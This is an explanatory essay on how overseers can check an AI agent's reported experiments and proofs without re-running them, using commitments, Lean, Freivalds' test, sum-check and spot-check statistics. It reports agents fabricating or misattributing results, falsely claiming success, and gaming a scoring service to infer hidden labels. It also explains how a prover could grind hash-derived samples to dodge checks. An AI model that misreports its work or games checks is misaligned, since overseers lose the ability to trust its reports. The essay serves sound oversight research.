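# Verifying an AI system's reported computations without re-running them

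## What an overseer is asked to accept

Verifiable computation is the study of how one party can check another's computation without redoing all of it. Computer scientists developed it for untrusted machines, and it is now relevant to AI systems that work for hours and then report what they did. The overseer is the person, institution or sometimes program that must decide whether to believe such a report. The prover is the party that did the work and offers evidence for it, either the AI system or the company running it. The obvious check is re-execution, which means repeating the whole computation and comparing results. But re-execution takes as much computation as the original work, and for some reports it checks the wrong thing.

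Suppose a research group tells an AI agent (a language model that can run commands and write files) to run 400 machine-learning experiments overnight. In the morning the group finds a table of 400 rows, each with a method, a random seed and a test accuracy. Below the table, the agent has written that "all runs completed" and that it discarded one method, method B, because its training was unstable.

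The example is invented, but people already run agents this way. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a program called autoresearch that typically gives each experiment five minutes on one graphics processor. VentureBeat reported that his agent completed 126 experiments in one night, and *Running Karpathy's autoresearch on Red Hat OpenShift AI* (Belio, 2026) describes 198 experiments without human intervention. At five minutes each, 400 experiments take about 33 hours of processor time, and re-running them would take another 33. Larger efforts cost more to repeat. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent roughly $18,000 running nine agents for five days.

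### Outputs, actions and reasons

The morning's report makes three different kinds of claim, and they need different evidence.

Row 212 of the table lists an accuracy of 0.847 for method C with seed 7. This is a claim about the output of a computation. It is true if running that program on that data with that seed gives 0.847, even if nobody has ever run it. To check the claim, the overseer needs a specification, meaning an exact statement of the computation and its inputs. Re-running the specified computation then shows whether the claim is true, up to small rounding differences between machines.

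This fails when the specification is loose. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) labelled 256 numerical claims in papers written by AI agents, and separated numbers with no source in the agent's files from real numbers taken from the wrong experiment, metric or run. The misattributed numbers were more common. If row 212 leaves out the seed, an overseer who searches the agent's files may well find 0.847 somewhere, but the match is very weak evidence because the overseer needs to know which run produced it. Even an exact specification can fail to capture what the overseer wanted. Wen and colleagues let agents submit answers to a scoring service as often as they liked. Some agents worked out the hidden correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. The service did return the resulting scores, and resubmitting the same answers would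 reproduce them.

"All runs completed" is a claim about an action. It is true if 400 processes started and finished that night. Re-running the experiments doesn't verify this. If the overseer re-runs row 212 and gets the reported 0.847, the agent may have run the experiment, copied the figure from somewhere or guessed well. *BOINC* (Anderson, 2019), which covers a platform for distributing scientific computing to volunteers' machines, describes an example. Some jobs, such as testing whether a number is prime, nearly always have the same answer, so a volunteer who returns that answer every time without computing anything will usually be right.

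An execution record, which logs commands, tool calls and outputs, can settle a claim about an action, but its value as evidence depends on who wrote it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proposes that an auditor name the necessary records and their writers before reading any of them, and then return one of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or undecidable. One run that demonstrably never finished is enough to contradict "all runs completed", but supporting that claim requires records that would have revealed any missing run. A log that only the agent wrote cannot meet that requirement. This is a practical concern. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a case in which an agent claimed success on all eight of its tasks and verification confirmed none.

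The explanation about method B is harder to verify. A re-run can confirm that training was unstable, but not that the agent discarded method B for that reason. The agent may have discarded it because it was slow, or because the wording of its instructions favoured method C, and cited the instability only afterwards. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it matches the process that produced the answer.

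A developer can save the text that a model wrote while working, and even the numerical states inside its network. But the text is another report by the same system, and the numerical states do not come with an explanation of the model's reasons. Asking the model again yields either the same explanation or a new one, and neither shows what happened during the original run. Alfaqeeh and colleagues, citing earlier experiments, note that a model's stated reasoning need not reflect the process that produced its answer, even when the model has no incentive to deceive.

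### Soundness and completeness

*Verifying computations without reexecuting them* (Walfish and Blumberg, 2015) precisely describes what a good check of a claim about an output must do. In its setup, the overseer (called the "verifier") sends the prover a program *p* and an input *x*. The prover returns a value *y* and claims that *y* = *p*(*x*).

Completeness means that if the claim is true and the prover follows the procedure, the overseer accepts. Soundness means that if the claim is false, the overseer accepts only with some small probability ε, stated in advance:

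for every *y* ≠ *p*(*x*) and every strategy of the prover, Pr[overseer accepts *y*] ≤ ε.

The probability comes from the overseer's own random choices. The words "every strategy" matter most, because they mean the overseer need not assume that the prover is honest or even competent. Either property is easy to get alone, since an overseer can get perfect soundness by rejecting every table or perfect completeness by accepting every table. Walfish and Blumberg also require that the check take less work than running *p* or cover programs that the overseer could not run, for instance because they use the prover's private data.

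The difficulty is making the check take less work than re-running the program. A prover could always hand over a full transcript with every intermediate value, but reading it would take the overseer just as much work. Some proof protocols let the overseer inspect only a few places in an encoded transcript, but they require considerable extra computation from the prover.

Many practical checks are good at either rejecting false results or accepting true ones, but not both. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that traces each number in an agent's paper to the agent's result files. Human annotators agreed with it on 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. But it certified only 23% of the claims, and the annotators judged most of the rest traceable too (57% in one sample, 72% in another). An overseer who treated uncertified numbers as false would reject more good numbers than bad ones.

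### From volunteer computing to AI agents

The idea of verifying a computation without re-running it predates the practical need for it. In 1991, Babai, Fortnow, Levin and Szegedy described a setup in which "a single reliable PC" could monitor "a herd of supercomputers" running unreliable software on untested hardware.

SETI@home, which began in May 1999, needed to check results from computers it could not trust. It sent radio-telescope data to home computers to search for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence, and active participation peaked at about one million people. After moving to the BOINC platform in 2005, the project sent each job to two computers and accepted the results if they agreed. Otherwise it sent the job to a third computer, and so on until there was a consensus. Even computers working correctly differ in the last digits, so the project allowed small differences. According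 to its retrospective, *SETI@home* (2025), frequencies had to match within 0.1 Hz, and quantities such as power within 1%. Duplication used half of the available computing power. The project later stopped duplicating most jobs on computers with a run of verified results, checking them only at random, and the overhead fell to a few percent.

Cloud computing created the same problem for ordinary businesses. *Toward practical and unconditional verification of remote computations* (Setty, Blumberg and Walfish, 2011) asked how to check that a remote computer, whether volunteered or rented, did what it was told without repeating the work. Walfish and Blumberg observed that by 2015 a graduate student could rent a hundred computers for twelve hours for less than $200, from a provider whose inner workings the student could not see and which had no strong incentive to ensure correctness.

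In the older work, the people who wanted the results specified the computation. The staff of SETI@home wrote the official program and divided the data into jobs, and a cloud customer supplies the code. In the overnight example, the AI agent writes the code, chooses the runs and writes the report, so there may be no exact specification until the agent produces one. The report's readers often never see the code or the logs. Sometimes the overseer is also an agent. In one case study in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the agent in charge, which had been told to double-check their work, caught all five before the final draft.

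### Error, skipped work and deception

*SETI@home* attributes wrong results from its volunteers to overheated or overclocked hardware, bugs in particular versions of the program, and people who tampered with it to get credit for jobs they had not done. *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013) describes a sister project designed on the principle that everything except its own servers is unreliable, perhaps maliciously so.

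The same categories apply to AI agents. In the overnight example, an error would be a script that attaches a score to the wrong seed. Skipped work would be an agent that stops after 250 runs and fills in the other 150 rows with plausible figures. Deliberate deception might be an agent that changes only the row that decides which method wins. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 117 agent-written papers with the agents' files and found both numbers that the underlying outputs contradicted and planned experiments that the agents had not carried out. Such a comparison shows that a number is wrong but not, by itself, whether the agent misreported it by accident or on purpose.

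An overseer can use the distinction between error, skipped work and deception without settling questions of intent, because the three differ in how the false report depends on the check. An error doesn't depend on the check. A prover that skips work does only as much as it needs to pass. A deceiver chooses its false report with the check in mind.

Duplication is good at catching random errors, such as those caused by overheating, because two unrelated machines seldom produce the same wrong answer. It does not catch a bug that both machines share, and Walfish and Blumberg point out that cloud hardware and software are often uniform. It also fails to catch skipped work whenever the answer is easy to guess, as with the prime numbers. Anderson recommends that such programs return extra output that depends on intermediate results, so that a volunteer has to do the calculation to produce it. For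 the 400 experiments, this might mean reporting the training error at every hundredth step. But a language model can invent a plausible series of training errors with little computation, so the extra output helps only if somebody compares it with an independent run. *Pipelined Algorithms to Detect Cheating in Long-Term Grid Computations* (2009) observes that duplication also fails against provers who coordinate their answers. Two copies of one AI model may make the same mistakes even without coordinating, so they are a weaker check than two strangers' home computers.

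Re-running a random sample of rows has a different weakness, because it relies on false rows being fairly common. A sample of ten will almost certainly expose an agent that made up 150 of the 400 rows, but it will miss a single altered row 39 times in 40.

Wen and colleagues kept their agents' shared findings and code outside the agents' own working environments so that the agents could not delete them by accident. This is a sensible guard against error, but it does not protect against fabrication, because the agents wrote the findings and the storage would also have preserved any they invented.

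### Hashes, Merkle trees and commitments

Random sampling also fails if the prover can revise its answers. Suppose the group announces that it will re-run rows 17, 212 and 390. An agent that made up the whole table can now run those three experiments and correct the rows. The prover therefore has to commit to its answers before it learns which ones will be checked. It can do this by sending a commitment, a short cryptographic value that binds it to a body of data without requiring it to send the data.

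Commitments of this kind use a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length string (256 bits for SHA-256). The same file always gives the same hash, even a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two files with the same hash. The agent could hash its entire results folder and send the hash to the group at dawn. But to check one row against that hash, the group would need the whole folder, which may hold gigabytes of logs and trained models.

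A Merkle tree, which Ralph Merkle patented in 1979, removes that burden. Take four entries, r1 to r4, write H for the hash function, and let "+" mean placing one string after another:

```
h1 = H(r1)    h2 = H(r2)    h3 = H(r3)    h4 = H(r4)
h12 = H(h1 + h2)            h34 = H(h3 + h4)
root = H(h12 + h34)
```

At dawn, the agent sends only the root. When the overseer later asks for the third entry, the agent returns r3 with h4 and h12. The overseer computes h3 from r3, h34 from h3 and h4, and the root from h12 and h34, then checks that this root matches the one it received. If the agent had altered r3 after dawn, it could pass this check only by finding a second input with the same hash somewhere along that path. The overseer never needs r1, r2 or r4. Checking one entry out of four requires two accompanying hashes, and checking one out of 400 requires at most nine, which total less than 300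 bytes.

A commitment shows that the agent has not changed its answer, but the answer may have been false from the start. An agent can commit to 400 invented rows and open any of them on request, and the overseer will discover the invention only by re-running a row. The root also doesn't cover anything the agent left out. Zhao constructs a case in which an agent's log records three emails, but the company's mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The log is signed, each entry contains a hash of the one before, and every cryptographic check passes. Similarly, an agent that ran 430 experiments could drop the thirty with the worst scores and commit to the remaining 400, and every row would verify.

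## Proofs that cost less to check than to compute

For some problems, a committed answer can come with a certificate. This is extra data that makes it easy for anyone, including an overseer, to check the answer directly, however the prover arrived at it.

Factoring is the standard example. Suppose an AI system reports that 8,051 is not prime and gives 83 and 97 as its factors. The overseer can confirm this by multiplying them, whether the system ran a good algorithm, ran a buggy one or guessed. For large numbers, checking the factors takes far less computation than finding them. In 2020, researchers factored RSA-250, a 250-digit number, using about 2,700 years of processor-core time, but a laptop can multiply the two factors in well under a second.

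Satisfiability problems work the same way. They ask for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, such as:

```
(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z)
```

Setting x and z to true and y to false makes all three clauses true, and the overseer can confirm this by reading each clause once. A formula with 300 variables has more possible assignments than there are atoms in the observable universe, but checking a proposed assignment still takes a single pass.

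Certifying that no assignment satisfies a formula is much harder than certifying that one does. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to show that one such formula has no solution, and their certificate took up about 200 terabytes. Similarly, an AI agent that reports that no staff schedule meets every constraint may have nothing short to attach as proof, whereas it could attach the schedule itself if it had found one.

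A mathematical proof is also a certificate, but a proof in ordinary prose needs an expert reader, and experts miss mistakes. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks that every step follows from fixed logical rules. The proof may come from a mathematician, a search program or a language model. The overseer still needs to make sure that the proof doesn't rely on the keyword "sorry", which makes Lean accept a gap, or on extra axioms, which can include the claim being proved.

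### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported from the repository. OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs might contain errors. For its much smaller release two months earlier, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI had helped to formalise the proofs in Lean.

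The October release therefore mixed certified results with reported ones. One day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated the central argument of one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but thought some of the proofs without Lean verification would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

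Outsiders don't have to rely on such estimates for the Lean proofs. For *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) compiled 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics and measured the proofs that Lean checks, without using OpenAI's model or needing its cooperation. The proofs were often clumsy. 40% of them would have been shorter without their intermediate claims, compared with 13% in Lean's main library of mathematics. Clumsiness doesn't affect a proof's validity or the kernel's check. For *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) read 38 of the 372 families looking for new techniques, but compiled no Lean code and expressly did not certify the proofs.

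For results without Lean proofs, the overseer has to rely on reviewers, who are increasingly AI systems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, a refereeing tool that runs on frontier language models. OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven other OpenAI preprints, all missed by OpenAI's internal review, although the main conclusions survived revision. In another case, GPT-6 Pro repaired a faulty proof, and three further AI reviews found nothing wrong with the repair. OSVerify then found an error that broke the proof. These reviews are useful evidence, but none comes with a stated probability of missing a false claim, so they don't provide soundness in the sense defined earlier.

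Other mathematicians can check a proof only if it is public. On October 26, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of one of the Millennium Prize problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reported that the company was withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

### The statement that Lean checks

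A Lean proof certifies a theorem as somebody wrote it in Lean, which may not be the theorem they had in mind. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for them. If someone uses natural numbers to express "income minus spending is at least zero", the statement is true even when spending exceeds income, and Lean will accept a proof of it.

Such mistakes are common even among careful people. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes fifty statements that were formalised by hand and reviewed. AI models asked to look for discrepancies then found mistakes in the formalisations of 11 of the 50 papers. In seven others, the original paper had left out an assumption, usually trivial, without which the theorem was false. FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, has had 511 corrections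 of this kind.

A formal proof may also differ from the written proof it is meant to verify. For example, the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of this, which factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model returned a correct Lean proof with the right factors, which compiled even though the written proof was wrong.

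Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's announced solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem requires five and uses a different calculation. They don't claim the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Both could be right, in which case Lean has certified the theorem but not the proof in the paper.

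An overseer can reduce the first risk by controlling the theorem statements. *Updates* (gasstationmanager, 2026), a blog post on AI-written Lean code, recommends keeping the statements in a separate directory and checking the submitted proofs against them with two tools, SafeVerify and Comparator. This stops the AI system from quietly proving something easier. A person still has to read the statements and the definitions they use, but these are usually far shorter than the proofs.

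### Freivalds' test

Most computations don't produce a result that is as easy to check as a pair of factors. The accuracy in row 212 of the overnight table comes from an enormous number of additions and multiplications, and a reader can't tell from the result alone whether they were done correctly. But much of that arithmetic consists of multiplying matrices (rectangular tables of numbers), and in 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a matrix product with less arithmetic than computing it requires.

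Suppose a prover claims that C is the product of A and B:

```
A = [1  2]     B = [5  6]     C = [19  22]
    [3  4]         [7  8]         [43  51]
```

The claim is false, because the bottom-right entry should be 3×6 + 4×8 = 50. To check the claim without computing the product, the overseer picks a random vector *r* of zeros and ones. It multiplies B by *r*, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times *r*. If C is the product, the two answers must agree.

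With *r* = (1,1), B*r* is (11,15) and A(B*r*) is (41,93), but C*r* is (41,94), so the overseer rejects C. With *r* = (1,0), B*r* is (5,7), and both A(B*r*) and C*r* are (19,43). The test misses the error because the zero in *r* cancels the second column of C, which contains the error. Of the four possible vectors, only (1,1) and (0,1) expose the error.

A wrong matrix of any size passes with probability at most one half. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry *d* in some row *i* and column *j*. Suppose the overseer has already chosen every entry of *r* except the *j*-th. Entry *i* of D*r* is then *s* if the last choice is 0 and *s* + *d* if it is 1, where *s* is fixed by the earlier choices. These differ, so at most one of them is zero. The test misses the error only if every entry of D*r* is zero, so it misses the error at most half the time.

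The bound doesn't depend on how many entries are wrong, so the test is much better than sampling at catching a single error. Re-running ten of the 400 experiments will usually miss one altered row, but Freivalds' test has at least an even chance of catching one altered entry among a million, because each number in C*r* can depend on an entire row of C. Each repeat with a fresh vector halves the chance of a miss, so twenty vectors bring it below one in a million.

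Multiplying two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns by the ordinary method takes *n*³ multiplications. The test needs three products of a matrix and a vector, which take at most *n*² multiplications each. When *n* is 1,000, the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications, while the test takes at most three million per vector, or sixty million for twenty vectors. The advantage grows with *n*, and it remains even against the fastest known multiplication algorithms, because the number of operations they need still grows faster than *n*².

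The prover must fix C before the overseer draws *r*, because a prover that knows *r* will be (1,0) can put anything in the second column of C. The test also relies on exact arithmetic, but neural networks usually round their numbers. A practical version therefore has to tolerate small differences or use whole numbers.

### The sum-check protocol

Freivalds' test works only for matrix products. In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published the sum-check protocol, which applies to a much wider range of computations. It lets an overseer check the sum of a polynomial's values over all inputs made of zeros and ones by asking the prover a short series of questions.

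Take *g*(*x*,*y*) = *x* + 2*y* + 3*xy*. Its values are 0 at (0,0), 2 at (0,1), 1 at (1,0) and 6 at (1,1), so the sum is 9. The protocol uses arithmetic modulo a prime number, here 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101. (The prime should be larger than any total of interest, because 9 and 110 count as the same number modulo 101.)

The prover claims that the total is 9. For its first message, it adds up *g* over the two values of *y* but leaves *x* as a variable X:

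```
g(X,0) + g(X,1) = X + (X + 2 + 3X) = 5X + 2
```

The overseer evaluates 5X + 2 at 0 and 1, gets 2 and 7, and confirms that they add up to 9. It doesn't yet know whether 5X + 2 is the right polynomial, so it draws a random challenge, say 4. At X = 4 the polynomial equals 22, so the prover now has to show that *g*(4,0) + *g*(4,1) = 22.

The prover's second message is the polynomial *g*(4,Y) = 4 + 14Y. Its values at 0 and 1 are 4 and 18, which add up to the required 22. The overseer draws a second challenge, 10. At Y = 10, the prover's polynomial equals 4 + 140 = 144, which is 43 modulo 101. The overseer then evaluates *g*(4,10) itself and also gets 4 + 20 + 120 = 144, or 43, so it accepts.

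Now suppose that the prover claims a total of 10. If it sends the honest message 5X + 2, the overseer rejects immediately, because 2 + 7 is not 10. The prover has to send some other polynomial, such as 6X + 2:

| Step | True total: 9 | False total: 10 |
|---|---|---|
| First message | 5X + 2 | 6X + 2 |
| Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | 2 + 7 = 9 | 2 + 8 = 10 |
| Its value at challenge 4 | 22 | 26 |
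| Second message | 4 + 14Y | 4 + 18Y |
| Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | 4 + 18 = 22 | 4 + 22 = 26 |
| Its value at challenge 10 | 43 | 83 |
| The overseer's own value of *g*(4,10) | 43, accept | 43, reject |

Every message in the right-hand column is consistent with the one before it, so the overseer detects the lie only when it evaluates *g*. If the first challenge had been 0, the prover could have escaped detection by answering honestly from then on, because the lines 6X + 2 and 5X + 2 agree when X is 0. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so at most one of the 101 possible challenges in each round lets the prover escape. Its total chance of success over the two rounds is at most 2/101, or about 2%. For a polynomial with *v* variables, each appearing to a power of at most *d*, the bound is *vd*/*p*, where *p* is the prime.

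Four terms are easy to add up directly, so this example saves the overseer no work. With 30 variables, the prover still has to add up more than a billion terms, but the overseer reads only 30 short messages and evaluates *g* once. If the prime is near 2⁶¹ and *d* is 1, the chance of accepting a false total is below one in a trillion, however much computing power the prover has.

### Checking a whole circuit

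The overseer's last step in sum-check is quick only if *g* is easy to evaluate, which it usually isn't for a long program. In 2008, Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum addressed this with a protocol that treats a program as a circuit, in which layers of addition and multiplication gates lead from the inputs to the output. The overseer knows the inputs and the claimed output. It uses sum-check to turn a claim about each layer into a claim about the layer before it, without reading all the values in between.

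For example, a small circuit might take the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4. Two gates compute 1×2 = 2 and 3×4 = 12, and a third adds the results to get 14. The arithmetic is again modulo 101.

1. The prover claims that the output is 14. It describes the two products with the line 2 + 10T, which is 2 at T = 0 and 12 at T = 1. The overseer checks that 2 + 12 = 14 and picks a random point, T = 7, where the line has the value 72.

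2. The overseer now wants to know whether the line through the true products really has the value 72 at that point. Any line's value at 7 is −6 times its value at 0 plus 7 times its value at 1. So the claim is that −6×(1×2) + 7×(3×4) = 72.

3. The overseer can write the inputs as a polynomial too. The formula 1 + 2B + C gives all four inputs, where B chooses the pair and C chooses the number within it. The weight is 13B − 6, which is −6 for the first pair and 7 for the second. The claim in step 2 is then a sum over B = 0 and B = 1 of (13B − 6)(1 + 2B)(2 + 2B), and sum-check applies.

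4. The prover multiplies this out and sends 52B³ + 54B² − 10B − 12. The overseer checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are −12 and 84, add up to 72. It then draws the challenge B = 5, where the message gives 7,788, or 11 modulo 101.

5. From the real inputs, the overseer computes 1 + 2×5 = 11 and 2 + 2×5 = 12. Multiplying these by the weight at B = 5, which is 59, also gives 7,788. It accepts.

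In a deeper circuit, the values 11 and 12 in step 5 would belong to another hidden layer. The prover would state them, the overseer would combine the two claims into one claim at a new random point, and the procedure would repeat until it reached the inputs. If the output is false, the claim about each subsequent layer is also false, except with a small probability at each step. The final claim is about the inputs, which the overseer has, so it can check that claim directly and find that it is false.

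The overseer's work grows with the size of the input and the number of layers, but only very slowly with the number of gates in each layer. This holds only if the wiring follows a regular pattern, which lets the overseer calculate the weights without listing every connection. Neural networks suit the method fairly well because their layers are wide and repetitive, but proving times for language models are still a serious obstacle.

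### Removing the interaction

The protocols so far require the overseer to be present to send challenges. This is inconvenient if the overseer is away when the agent finishes, or if many people want to check the same result. In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir described a way to remove this interaction, in which the prover computes each challenge itself by hashing all the messages it has sent so far.

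In the sum-check example, the prover would hash the description of *g*, the claimed total of 9 and the message 5X + 2, then reduce the hash modulo 101 to get the first challenge. It would add the second message and hash again to get the second challenge. Anyone can later recompute the hashes and check the exchange from a single file. The prover cannot choose its message to suit the challenge, because changing the message changes the challenge.

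In a live exchange, a dishonest prover with a 2% chance of success will probably be caught at the first attempt. With Fiat–Shamir, it can test false messages on its own computer and publish only the one that works, which should take about fifty tries. Designers therefore use much larger numbers, so that cheating would take an infeasible number of attempts.

Soundness then also depends on the hash function behaving like a source of random challenges, an assumption that can fail. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov attacked a widely studied proof system based on the Goldwasser–Kalai–Rothblum protocol. They showed how to turn any circuit into another that computes the same function but lets a prover "prove" a false output. An overseer is exposed to this attack if the prover writes the circuit, as an AI agent that writes its own code might. The overseer is safer supplying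 the circuit or generating it with a trusted compiler.

### Probabilistically checkable proofs

Another family of methods lets the overseer read only a few randomly chosen bits of a long proof. In an ordinary proof, the only mistake might be on a line the overseer skipped. These methods use probabilistically checkable proofs, which are encoded so that any attempt to prove a false claim creates inconsistencies throughout the text.

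Polynomials make errors easy to detect with random checks. If a prover lists the values of 6X + 2 for every X from 0 to 100, when it should have listed those of 5X + 2, the list is wrong in 100 of its 101 places, so checking one value at random will almost always reveal the error. The PCP theorem of 1992, a much more general result, states that any conventional proof can be rewritten so that a checker reads only a fixed number of bits, however long the proof is. The checker always accepts a valid proof, and it rejects any supposed proof of a false claim at least half the time.

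In 1992 Joe Kilian used a Merkle tree to stop the prover from changing the proof after learning which bits the overseer will check. Silvio Micali later used hashing to choose those bits, which removed the interaction. Both methods are sound only against provers that cannot break the hash function, whereas the interactive sum-check protocol needs no such assumption.

Early systems of this kind were far too slow to use. In 2012 researchers at the University of Texas at Austin reduced the computation that one of them required by a factor of about 10²⁰, but the title of their paper described the result as practical only "sometimes".

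### Zero knowledge

A company may want to prove that its model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, but the protocols above can leak private data. If *g* had been secret, the message 5X + 2 would have revealed that *g*'s values add up to 2 when *x* is 0 and 7 when *x* is 1.

A proof is zero-knowledge if the overseer learns nothing from it except that the claim is true. Goldwasser, Micali and Charles Rackoff made this idea precise in the 1980s. Roughly, someone who knows only that the claim is true, and none of the secrets, must be able to generate fake transcripts that look just like real ones. If the overseer could have written such a transcript alone, reading a real one cannot have taught it anything about the secret. (The fakes don't undermine soundness, because their author can choose the challenges first, which a real prover cannot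 do.)

In sum-check, the prover can hide *g* by combining it with a random polynomial it committed to in advance. Each message then describes the combination, and the random part masks the secret values. The final check needs similar protection so that the overseer can verify a value of *g* without seeing it.

With these tools, a company could publish a commitment to a model's weights and then prove that each answer came from them. Customers would know that the company had not switched to a cheaper model for some answers, but they would not know that the committed model was the one it had advertised or tested unless somebody had checked the commitment at the time of the test.

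### The choice of function

The theorems behind these methods all have the same form. If the overseer's challenges are unpredictable, the hash function has the properties the proof requires, and the checking software works as designed, then a false claim about a specified function will pass with at most a stated probability. This is a very strong guarantee about an output and requires no trust in the AI system, but the theorems assume that the function has already been specified.

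If the program behind row 212 measures accuracy on the data it used for training, its score will be misleadingly high, and a valid proof will still confirm that the program outputs 0.847. A proof system would also have certified every score that Wen and colleagues' agents got by working out the hidden labels. A group can prevent some of these problems by specifying the evaluation code and the test data before the agent starts, but it must still judge whether that code measures what it cares about.

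The agent's explanation for dropping method B is even harder to verify with a proof. A company could in principle prove that its model generated the explanation from certain weights and a certain prompt. But the specified function would be the one that turns a prompt into text, so the proof would be valid even if the explanation were false.

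## The mathematics of spot checks and redundancy

Proof systems cover every step of a computation, but they make the prover do a great deal of extra work. An overseer can avoid most of this extra work with a spot check, which means re-running a random part of the computation. It can also use redundancy, which means giving the same task to several provers and comparing their answers. Both usually give weaker guarantees than a proof.

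### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose the agent in the overnight example fabricated 20 of its 400 rows, and the group re-runs 50 rows chosen at random. Any one fabricated row escapes with probability 350/400, because 350 rows are outside the sample. If it escapes, 349 of the other 399 rows are outside the sample, so the next fabricated row escapes with probability 349/399, and so on:

```
Pr[all 20 escape] = 350/400 × 349/399 × ... × 331/381 ≈ 0.065
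```

The group therefore catches the agent more than 90% of the time. But if the agent fabricated just one row, only the first factor applies, and the group misses that row 87.5% of the time.

| Fabricated rows | All escape 50 checks | All escape 200 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 50% |
| 5 | 51% | 3% |
| 10 | 26% | 0.09% |
| 20 | 6.5% | under 0.0001% |

If a fraction *f* of a table's rows is false, *n* random checks miss all the false rows with probability at most (1 − *f*)ⁿ, regardless of the table's size. When 5% of the rows are false, 59 checks will find a false row at least 95% of the time.

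A clean sample therefore limits how many rows are likely to be false. If the agent had fabricated 22 or more rows, all 50 checks would come back clean less than 5% of the time. But a clean sample is poor evidence that every row is true. To have a 95% chance of catching a single false row, the group would have to re-run 380 of the 400 experiments.

How much one false row matters depends on the conclusion. Suppose the group wants the average accuracy of method C over 100 runs. Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so one false row can shift the average by at most 0.01. But if the agent reports that its best run reached 0.91, one false row could be the whole basis for the claim.

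*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies computations that rely on many outside answers, for instance from human judges or a database. It calls a computation robust if its output stays the same when a small fraction ε of those answers is wrong. For robust computations, one of the paper's protocols needs only about 1/ε checks. If any single wrong answer could change the output, the overseer may have to check them all, and the paper cites a proof that no general method avoids this.

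The group could re-run the winning row to check whether the 0.91 is genuine, but that would not show whether the agent lowered the score of another method that did better.

Uniformly random checks also work badly if errors cluster. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, found that when a company secretly substitutes another model, the discrepancies appear mostly in the network's late layers. A check of one random neuron often misses them, so their protocol checks a connected path from the output back to the input.

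### Committing before the draw

These probabilities assume that the agent committed to its table, for instance by sending the root of a Merkle tree, before anyone drew the sample. Otherwise the agent could run only the 50 sampled experiments and invent the rest.

The sample must also be unpredictable when the agent commits. Suppose the group derives the sample from a hash of the root to save a step, as in the Fiat–Shamir method. An agent with 20 fabricated rows can change a character in a log, compute the new root and see which rows it selects. About 6.5% of roots select no fabricated row, so the agent needs about 15 attempts on average, and each takes almost no computation.

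The group can avoid this by drawing the rows itself after it receives the root. If many parties need to trust the draw, they can use a verifiable random function, which produces a number that outsiders cannot predict but can check afterwards. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses one to choose which parts of a language model's computation to re-run when the model runs on strangers' machines.

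### When cheating does not pay

A check that usually misses can still deter cheating if the penalty is large enough. Let *p* be the probability of detection, *s* what the prover saves if nobody notices, and *F* the penalty if somebody does. The prover's expected gain from cheating is (1 − *p*)*s* − *pF*, so cheating doesn't pay if:

```
pF ≥ (1 − p)s
```

With 50 checks, *p* is 12.5% if the agent fabricates one row, so the penalty must be at least seven times the saving. Fabricating a row saves the agent five minutes of processor time, so a penalty of 35 minutes is enough. Fabricating 20 rows saves 100 minutes, but *p* rises to 93.5%, so a penalty of seven minutes is enough. A penalty of 35 minutes therefore makes any amount of fabrication unprofitable.

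This calculation counts only processor time. If the agent is rewarded for finding a method that beats the others, one false row could be worth the whole reward, and the penalty would need to be seven times the reward.

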